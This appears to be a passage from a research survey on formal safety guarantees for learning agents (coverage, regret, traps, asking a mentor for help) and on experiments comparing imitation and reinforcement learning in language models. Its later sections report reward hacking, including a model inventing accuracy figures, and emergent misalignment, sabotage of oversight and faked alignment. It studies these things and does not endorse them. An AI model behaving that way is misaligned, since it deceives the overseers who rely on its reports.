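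Pessimism also makes the policy miss good options that are unfamiliar. Leike and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended but that turned the game in its favour. A pessimistic model trained on human opinions might well have ruled it out. Correct lower limits are also hard to find, because developers have to estimate a large neural network's uncertainty, and pessimism fails wherever the network is wrongly confident.

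### Guarantees that assume coverage

With pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy, instead of every policy that training might reach. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes this weaker requirement as the recent trend in theories of learning from fixed data, and extends it to data on people's preferences.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the number of samples needed when the set of situations is small. Ignoring constants, a learner needs about S·H²·C*/ε² samples to come within ε of the best policy, where S is the number of situations and H is the number of steps. C* is the largest ratio, across all pairs of a situation and an action, of how often the best policy produces the pair to how often the data include it. With 20 situations, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the learner needs a million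 samples if C* is 5, and 200 million if C* is 1,000. If C* is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that produced the data.

Counting situations instead of whole sequences can make the ratio much smaller. In Jiang and Xie's example, the situation never changes and the data come from random choices between two actions, so the ratio is only 2 however long the task lasts. This doesn't help as much with language models, because a model's situation includes the text it has written so far, which can vary enormously.

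Good coverage isn't enough either when the learner has to estimate long-term values. Jiang and Xie describe a standard method that estimates them by repeated regression, using its previous estimates to calculate each new set of labels. The estimates can grow without limit even with unlimited data and a class of functions that contains the right answer. Theorems that rule this out assume that the class also contains the right answer to every intermediate regression. Enlarging the class can make this assumption fail because it adds new intermediate regressions, whereas in supervised learning a larger class makes it easier to include the right answer.

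Coverage is the hardest assumption to check, because developers can't calculate C* without knowing the best policy, which is what they are trying to find. They can compare the data with a policy they have already trained, but their labelled data come mostly from existing systems. The more a new policy improves on those systems by doing something unfamiliar, the less the guarantee applies to it.

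## Why good average performance does not rule out rare disasters

The theorems on reward models and fixed data limit only how badly a policy does on average, even when the data cover every situation. If a system makes a million decisions and no loss can count for more than 1, a single disaster adds at most 0.000001 to the average loss, and a spelling mistake could add just as much.

Giving disasters a larger loss doesn't solve this, because regret bounds grow in proportion to the largest possible loss. For a million predictions and 1,024 rules, the online bound √(½T ln|H|) allows about 1,860 more mistakes than the best rule makes. If serious mistakes count 1,000 times as much, the bound is also 1,000 times larger, so it still allows about 1,860 serious mistakes.

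More experience doesn't help either. Going from 1 million predictions to 100 million cuts the extra mistakes the bound allows per prediction to a tenth, but allows ten times as many in total. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that when harm is irreparable, the total chance of a disaster has to approach zero, not just the average chance per decision. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a million decisions have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. To keep that total chance below 1 per cent, the chance per decision has to be about one in 100 million.

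### Credit earned on trivial predictions

Christiano's Arbital essay on online guarantees describes how a predictor could have a good total score and still fail whenever it matters. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the predictor does at least as well overall as any strategy a person could use, and the predictor is much better than people at predicting some trivial detail. Each time it gets the detail right, it gains enough of a lead to offset getting an important prediction completely wrong, so the guarantee still holds.

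For example, suppose that 9,900 out of 10,000 predictions concern a detail that looks random to people, so a person gets half of them (4,950) wrong. The predictor gets only 4,700 of these wrong. The other 100 predictions matter, and a person gets them all right. The predictor can get all 100 wrong and still make fewer mistakes in total (4,800) than the person (4,950).

Christiano considers this very unnatural behaviour for a predictor, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out. His remedy is to also compare the predictor with simple modifications of itself. One modification would use the predictor for the trivial detail and a person's judgement for everything important. It would make 4,700 mistakes, 100 fewer than the predictor.

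This is enough only if the guarantee allows little regret. If the predictor compares only two strategies, the standard bound for 10,000 predictions is about 59 mistakes, so on average it could get at most about 59 of the 100 important predictions wrong. With 1,024 modifications, the bound is 186, so the predictor could again get all 100 wrong. Christiano himself calls the approach unsatisfying.

### When retraining comes in time

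In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Good average performance is enough in such situations. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but its developers can retrain it on the new inputs before the mistakes add up to much. In a high-stakes situation, even one mistake may be unacceptable.

His formal goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than

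ρk√T

Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take effect. Suppose a system answers customers' emails, a bad answer costs at most £1, and retraining takes effect after 100 emails. Ignoring constants, the shortfall over a million emails is at most £1 × 100 × √1,000,000 = £100,000, or 10p per email. Over 100 million emails, the bound falls to 1p per email. But if one email could reveal the company's bank passwords and cost it £10 million, the bound for a million emails would be £1 trillion, which is too large to be useful.

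Christiano argues for this bound but doesn't fully prove it. He assumes that developers can score decisions accurately, which is the part of alignment he wants to isolate. The mathematics also requires a convex loss function, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Neural networks don't have convex loss functions, but he expects retraining to work about as well for them, and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this.

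A situation counts as low-stakes only if no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or take resources from people. Christiano leaves catastrophes as a separate problem because he doesn't yet know how to define that problem well. He also doesn't think low stakes make AI safe. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things could go wrong through thousands of small changes, none of them disastrous by itself.

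### States with no way back

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. Suppose a machine has two buttons. One gives 1 point every time, and the other breaks the machine so that it never gives points again. A learner with no prior knowledge has to find out which button is which.

The learner can find out which button is the trap only by pressing one. Say it presses A first with probability p. If A is the trap, it breaks the machine with probability p, and if B is the trap, it does so with probability 1 − p. One of these probabilities must be at least ½. Over 1,000 turns, the learner therefore loses at least 500 points on average in one of the two cases. If it never presses anything, it loses all 1,000.

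In the supervised version of this game, the learner predicts which button gives the reward and then sees the answer. A wrong prediction doesn't change the next example, so the learner loses only 1 point and gets everything right from then on. With the machine, one press teaches the learner just as much but may leave it unable to use what it has learned.

Most guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the environment has no traps or that the learner can start again after each attempt. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for general environments under these assumptions keep exploring at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. An agent that presses a random button on 1 per cent of its turns will break the machine after about 200 turns on average. Breaking the machine does no harm in a simulation, but a simulation may leave out details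 that matter in surgery or on a spacecraft.

### Handing the decision to an adviser

A learner can avoid traps only if it has some prior knowledge, and people often know what is dangerous without being able to write it down as a formula. Kosoy therefore lets the agent hand any decision to an adviser, who acts on its behalf while it watches. She makes two assumptions about the adviser:

- The adviser never enters a trap.
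- In every state, the adviser has more than some minimum probability ε of choosing an action that is best in the long run.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, one of which must be right. Each describes both how the world works and how the adviser behaves. The agent takes an action only if the adviser might take it under every hypothesis still in consideration, and otherwise delegates to the adviser. If the right hypothesis is still in consideration, any action the agent takes must be safe, because the adviser never enters traps. In the two-button example, the agent would delegate once, see which button the adviser presses, and learn the answer without losing a point.

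The agent can also end up doing better than the adviser. Suppose a third button is safe but gives only half a point, and the adviser presses it 90 per cent of the time and the best button the other 10 per cent. Once the agent knows which button is best and that the adviser sometimes presses it, the agent can press it every time.

For an agent that plans far enough ahead, Kosoy proves that the average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most a constant times

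(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ))^¼

A is the number of actions, t measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and γ is the discount factor. The agent plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. If this horizon becomes 16 times longer, the bound on the average loss halves and the number of delegations roughly doubles, so the adviser has to make a smaller share of the decisions.

The bound gets much worse as the number of hypotheses, N, increases. Going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 multiplies N⁶ ln N by 3 trillion, so the agent would need a horizon 3 trillion times longer to keep the same bound. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, such as ones that depend on the number of states instead. The agent also discards hypotheses that become very improbable, which leaves a small chance, included in the bound on its loss, that it will discard the right one.

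### Planning for the worst plausible case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent in a much wider range of environments, where the same state may never occur twice. The agent has many models of the world and gives each a probability. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then rates each plan by its worst expected result under any of these models, and chooses the plan with the best rating.

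Suppose β is 0.95 and four models have probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 per cent. The first three add up to 98 per cent, which exceeds β, so the agent ignores the fourth. If a bold plan is worth 0.9 under the first two models but 0 under the third, and a dull plan is worth 0.6 under all three, the agent chooses the dull plan. If the fourth model alone predicted that the dull plan would end in disaster, the agent would ignore that risk unless β were at least 0.98.

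Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it also learns from a mentor, who sometimes acts for it. The agent always defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of 0. It may also defer if models drawn at random from its beliefs suggest that the mentor would probably do much better. Having the mentor act is safer than having the mentor approve the agent's plans, because people may approve a dangerous plan without recognising the danger, even if they would never have thought of the plan themselves.

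The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, provided that a program within certain limits on time and memory could recognise it. Nobody has to tell the agent what the event is. Over its whole lifetime, the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

Here w is the initial probability of the true model. The constant c compares it with a second model, which agrees with the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The evidence can't favour the true model over the second one until the event happens. The same problem arises with Cohen and colleagues' ideal imitator, but here it makes the agent safer. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the second model into account and assigns no value to any action that would cause the event.

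The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its probability, and describing the event takes 20 bits. Then c is about one in a million. Even if earlier training had brought w close to 1, the agent would need β of about 0.99999999 to have a 99 per cent chance of never causing the event.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that in the limit the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. The agent can even do better than its mentor. If the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin and one earns twice the reward, the agent learns to favour it. But these results assume that the true world and the mentor are both among the agent's models, and they don't limit how long the learning takes or how often the agent asks for help along the way. The agent is also impractical to compute unless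 its set of models is very simple.

The theorem applies to good and bad events alike, so it also discourages the agent from causing good ones for the first time, such as curing a disease. It also does not rule out the mentor causing a disaster.

### Safe eventually or safe throughout

Asymptotic guarantees describe only what happens as time goes to infinity. According to one argument, even an AI system that learned human values properly could have only this kind of safety guarantee. If the system can learn any values from what it observes, some observations would lead it to conclude that people were better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, so there is a tiny chance that they would produce those observations. Nobody can therefore prove that the system will be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. In the long run, though, such errors should be rare enough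 for a competent learner to allow for them.

The argument is right about a probability of exactly 1, but no physical machine could meet that standard. A guarantee that limits the chance of disaster to one in a billion would be enough for most purposes. Kosoy's bound limits the expected loss, including the loss from falling into a trap, at any sufficiently long horizon, so it is not merely asymptotic. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime, although their performance results are asymptotic. Both guarantees assume that the computer works correctly, so engineers would have to add the risk of hardware faults separately.

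An asymptotic guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that one common version only requires the agent to do as well as any policy could from its current state. An agent that has broken the machine meets that standard, because no policy could then get any reward.

### Similar situations and how many there are

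Kosoy's agent works in a world with a limited number of states, but a surgeon or a driver never faces exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell showed in 2024 that when situations don't repeat exactly, an agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right action. The agent can't ask about every region, so it has to guess in the others.

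They also describe an algorithm that avoids this under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary supervised learning. And an action that is safe in one situation must be almost as safe in similar ones. For example, advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray should usually apply to a 3.1-millimetre spot. The agent mostly follows a supervised learner's prediction of what the mentor would do, but asks the mentor for help when it has never seen the mentor take that action in a similar enough situation. The supervised learner keeps the number of mistakes small, and asking for help keeps each mistake from being very harmful.

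The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a world with traps. As far as its authors know, it gives the first proof that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor and gradually stop asking for help in a world with infinitely many states and no resets. Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one aims only to match the mentor.

If n numbers describe each situation, the bounds on regret and on questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

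| Numbers describing a situation | Share of the first million decisions on which the agent may ask | Decisions before that share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It learns slowly, and it has to measure the similarity of situations perfectly and observe everything relevant about them. They suggest giving the agent earlier examples could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks, because it wouldn't have to learn everything by asking.

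*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives the agent the option of doing nothing, which always earns 0, instead of help from a mentor. Acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations and experiments only where it can be sure that a mistake wouldn't be catastrophic. This fails if every situation is very unfamiliar, and the bound again gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions grows. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, for example halfway through an operation.

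*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) again considers an agent with mentors in very general environments. The agent defers to a mentor at random times and whenever it loses confidence that it can earn close to the maximum reward. The paper proves that the agent has low regret compared with the best of several mentors, even though it consults them less and less. But the agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical ideal that considers every computable environment, so nobody could run it exactly.

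*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a cautious agent on a problem much like the two buttons. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the option with the higher reward can be a trap. Ordinary Bayesian agents that started with the mistaken belief that the world was mostly safe kept choosing the trap and had many catastrophes. The infra-Bayesian agent had fewer because it prepares for both cases instead of assigning a probability to the world being safe. Its caution also meant that it earned substantially less reward than the other agents when the world was fairly safe.

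None of these guarantees applies to today's large AI systems. The infra-Bayesian experiment had only two options, and each theorem depends on something developers can't currently provide, such as a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth or a perfect measure of similarity. Developers can still build a system that asks a person before doing anything unfamiliar, but Plaut and colleagues describe perfect detection of unfamiliar situations as a major open problem.

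## What language models trained by imitation and by reward show

Today's language models come with no usable guarantee, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether training on reward makes them less safe than imitation does. Developers usually train a model by imitation first. It learns to predict text and then, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), to imitate a smaller set of chosen responses. Developers then train it on reward, using scores from a reward model, a program or another language model.

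### The argument over using less RL

Some alignment researchers think that, for a given level of capability, a system trained with less RL is less risky. Developers can read an imitator's examples before training and make a reasonable guess at how it will behave. A reward learner has to discover how to score highly, and it may do so by exploiting a flaw that nobody had noticed. One proposal is to sort a large, fixed collection of responses into "good enough" and "not good enough", using whatever would have scored them in RL. A model then learns to imitate both kinds, without being trained to raise a score, and developers ask it only for the good kind.

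Others think that the label "RL" is a poor guide to risk, and that the source of the data and the quality of the feedback matter more. If a two-legged robot earns a reward only for reaching a mountain top 15 kilometres away, and training succeeds at all, it could end up with almost any way of moving, including one that uses a bug in the simulator to fling itself through the air. If the robot is instead scored on every foot placement, it has hardly more freedom than an imitator, yet both cases are RL. Imitation doesn't make a policy safe either if the policy copies a dangerous reward learner.

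Byrnes shares the worry about RL but thinks powerful systems will need it anyway. His example is an AI that invents a new kind of business, founds the company and builds it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Nobody can supply examples of a business that nobody has tried, or label every thought that goes into running it. He argues that people can do such things, but that their brains use RL. He also offered a made-up chess variant as a task that needs RL, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that an old-fashioned chess program with edited rules could play it. He admits that some other method might work for the company too. If none does, avoiding RL means not building such systems, and developers who build them anyway can choose only how much RL to use and what kind.

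A fair test would compare equally capable systems that differ only in how much RL training they received. The experiments that come closest use fairly small models, and several change the data as well as the training method.

### New rules and old skills

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images, on two tasks, then tested it under changed rules. In one task, the model had to make 24 from four playing cards, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, so a king, a 10 and two 2s gave 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so the same hand needed 13 + 10 + 2/2. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets, answering with compass directions in training and with turns such as "left" and "right" in the test.

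Chu and colleagues started both methods from the same model and gave them equal computing power. The table shows the percentage of hands solved or of correct steps under the changed rules:

| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

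RL raised every score and SFT lowered them all, but the paper's title is too strong. The models could revise their answers after a program checked them, and RL's gain in the text card game was only about half a point with one check, compared with six points with ten. Without earlier imitation training, every RL run on the card game failed because the model's answers rambled too much to earn rewards. RL also couldn't repair a model that too much fine-tuning had already tied to the training rule.

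The two methods also learned from different data, since SFT used a fixed set of answers and RL used the model's own attempts. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap in generalization largely to data and tries to narrow it by filtering the fine-tuning examples.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated the effect of the data from that of the method. They trained a small Qwen model on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated knowledge, common sense and programming. RL improved the model at the new task and barely changed its scores on the unrelated tests. SFT also improved the new task but lowered those scores, most steeply when the new task was maths. However, the example answers for maths came from DeepSeek R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o, so the SFT models were copying other models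 while the RL models learned from their own attempts.

They therefore tried some mixtures of the two methods. In one, the model trained only on its own correct answers, which is effectively SFT, and it forgot about as little as with ordinary RL. In another, it learned from both right and wrong answers written by other models, and it forgot about as much as with SFT. A model that imitated the answers of an RL-trained model also did as well as one trained with RL. The source of the answers explains the difference in forgetting better than the training method does.

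How much a model forgot closely followed how far training had moved its outputs on the new task, measured by KL divergence. For example, suppose a network sees a handwritten 4 and any even digit counts as a correct answer. It starts by giving each of the five even digits a probability of 18 per cent, and the odd digits 10 per cent in total. RL could raise each even digit to 20 per cent, a divergence of about 0.11 nats. SFT on examples that always answer "0" puts all the probability on 0, a divergence of about 1.7 nats. Both networks are now always right, but the second has moved much further. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran a version of this task and chose the SFT labels to stay as close as possible to the original network, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL.

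*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for training models to reason more briefly. Training on fresh samples from the current model shortened its reasoning and preserved its accuracy. The same kind of training on a fixed data set shortened the reasoning less and made the model much less accurate.

Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test whether models forget to refuse dangerous requests, but other researchers have compared ways of teaching them to refuse. According to *Beyond SFT* (2025), training models to imitate safe responses helps with some data sets, makes no difference or does harm with others, and often weakens reasoning. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a teacher model corrected the student model's own responses. Across five model configurations, this improved safety and preserved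 reasoning more than matched training on fixed examples did. Training a model on its own responses can therefore make it safer if the feedback is good.

### Misalignment that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as teaching material. Betley's team used only imitation, so avoiding RL does not by itself prevent misalignment.

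Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and found that RL can have the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in four of the same subjects, and found significant misalignment in many of them. Because a grader's score carries so little information, Wang and colleagues suspect that the models already contained something like a malicious character, which either kind of training could bring out.

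These results don't show whether RL or SFT is worse, because the researchers used different models for the two methods. For RL, they also picked the last version of each model before too many of its answers became incoherent. Comparisons within each method are more informative. Under RL, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it, but under SFT there was no such difference.

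A likely reason is that RL can strengthen only what a model already does. In 100,000 training samples, a model that gives a malicious answer once in 10,000 attempts will give about ten, and a bad grader can reward them. A model that gives one in 10 million will probably give none. With SFT, the training data supplies the malicious answers to both models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) supports this explanation. In one environment, two models without safety training learned harmful exploits under RL, while safety-trained chat models of the same size learned few or none. But the paper also found that safety training can have the opposite effect, depending on the environment's design.

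Rates of emergent misalignment are hard to compare across studies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the threshold researchers set for misalignment. They tested 8 models with 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar rates could misbehave in very different ways.

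Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect too in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, but in Rao's experiments, most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared after they controlled for response length.

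Emergent misalignment also depends on the amount of training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that it appears late in fine-tuning, when the model has nearly finished learning the task. Stopping early prevented it and kept 93 per cent of the task performance on average. With medical data, though, stopping early prevented the spread to untruthful answers in only 67 per cent of cases. One study may therefore find more misalignment than another simply because it trained its models for longer.

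### One bad teacher and three ways to learn from it

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, come closer to changing only the method. They fine-tuned a well-behaved model on one kind of bad response, such as harmful medical advice, and used the result as a teacher. The student was a fresh copy of the original model. It learned from the teacher on harmless prompts in one of three ways:

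- In SFT, the student imitates the teacher's responses.
- In full distillation, it learns from the same responses but matches the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.

The third method resembles RL because the student acts and gets a score, but it gets a score for each token instead of one for the whole response. All three methods used the same prompts and the same amount of training. For the first two methods, the researchers removed any teacher response that looked misaligned.

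The table shows what percentage of the answers given afterwards by students based on Llama-3.1-8B were coherent but misaligned. The figure was 6.7 per cent for the original model and 83.3 per cent for the teachers.

| Method | After varied prompts | After maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Full distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

With varied prompts, the student ended up about 10 points worse after learning from its own responses than after plain imitation. With maths problems, it ended up about one point worse after imitation. The choice of prompts made a much bigger difference, between 32 and 43 points. In a test with another model, Qwen3-14B, removing misaligned responses from the student's own writing left students about as misaligned as they were without the filter.

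Distillation also let Askin and colleagues use one model to write the responses and another, the teacher, to judge them. The students' misalignment depended far more on the teacher than on the model that wrote the responses. When the teacher was a model misaligned on medical tutoring, students had an average misalignment rate of 53 per cent with the teacher's own responses and 52 per cent with those of a model misaligned on summarising sports. When the sports model was the teacher, the rates were 16 per cent with its own responses and 13 per cent with the medical model's. An aligned teacher restored good behaviour under all three methods.

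These results favour the view that the quality of the feedback matters more than whether the training is called supervised learning or RL. They also weaken one argument for imitation, that developers can inspect the examples before training, because the SFT students learned from responses that a filter had passed as harmless. But every student started as a copy of the model that its teacher came from, so the same may not happen with examples written by people. The students also didn't have to search for a way to earn a reward, and people who want less RL worry about that search.

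### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated, without doing the task as intended. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models office-like computer tasks that allowed improper shortcuts. In one case, a model had to build a small prediction program and measure its accuracy, but it reported made-up figures.

The main comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3 then received mainly supervised fine-tuning, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to RL. V3 took improper shortcuts 0.6 per cent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 per cent, and the gap was large on all four kinds of task.

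This is some of the best evidence for using less RL, but Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in all their later training, not only in RL. R1-Zero was not trained on the examples of good behaviour that V3 learned from, which could explain part of the gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the comparison suggestive and advises against combining reward-hacking rates from different tests.

OpenAI's models show the same pattern, with a rate of 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 11.8 per cent for the reasoning model o3. But o3 also completed more of the tasks, so capability may explain some of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no improper shortcuts on the standard tasks, though Thaman says they were also trained with RL. RL training therefore doesn't always make a model cheat often, at least on tasks like these.

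Cheating could do more harm if it spread to other behaviour. In late 2025, Anthropic researchers studied models that had learned to cheat during RL on coding tasks. According to Thaman's summary, learning to cheat could lead to broad misalignment in some evaluations, including sabotage and pretending to be aligned, and certain precautions reduced these effects. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but wasn't broadly misaligned.

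Imitation can also teach cheating. In another 2025 study that Thaman cites, models that had imitated minor cheating later cheated in new ways and sometimes did unrelated harm. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes how cheating learned from SFT examples can carry over into a later round of RL. Someone who tested only the final model might blame RL for cheating that began with imitation.

A better way to test the effect of feedback is to keep RL and change only whether cheating is rewarded. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) makes this comparison with Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained some copies on 103 coding problems in an environment that rewarded cheating, and others in a version without the loopholes. Before RL, they trained some models on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this would prevent cheating from leading to wider misalignment,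 but cheating still led to it.

Closing loopholes greatly reduces cheating even after training is over. When Thaman tightened the test environment, the average rate of cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the models still completed about as many tasks. The models cheated less when they had less opportunity, but this doesn't show that training them in such an environment would have made them more honest.

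Reward learners can also discover ways to cheat that nobody demonstrated, so developers have to find the flaws in their scoring before the models do. That is probably more difficult on harder tasks. Thaman also made versions of the tasks that took more work to complete honestly but had the same shortcuts, and all 13 models cheated more often on them. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 per cent, and the two Claude models' rates rose from zero to 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, although increases that small could be chance. If Byrnes is right, developers will need RL most for tasks too hard for anyone to demonstrate, and cheating on those tasks may also be the hardest to spot.
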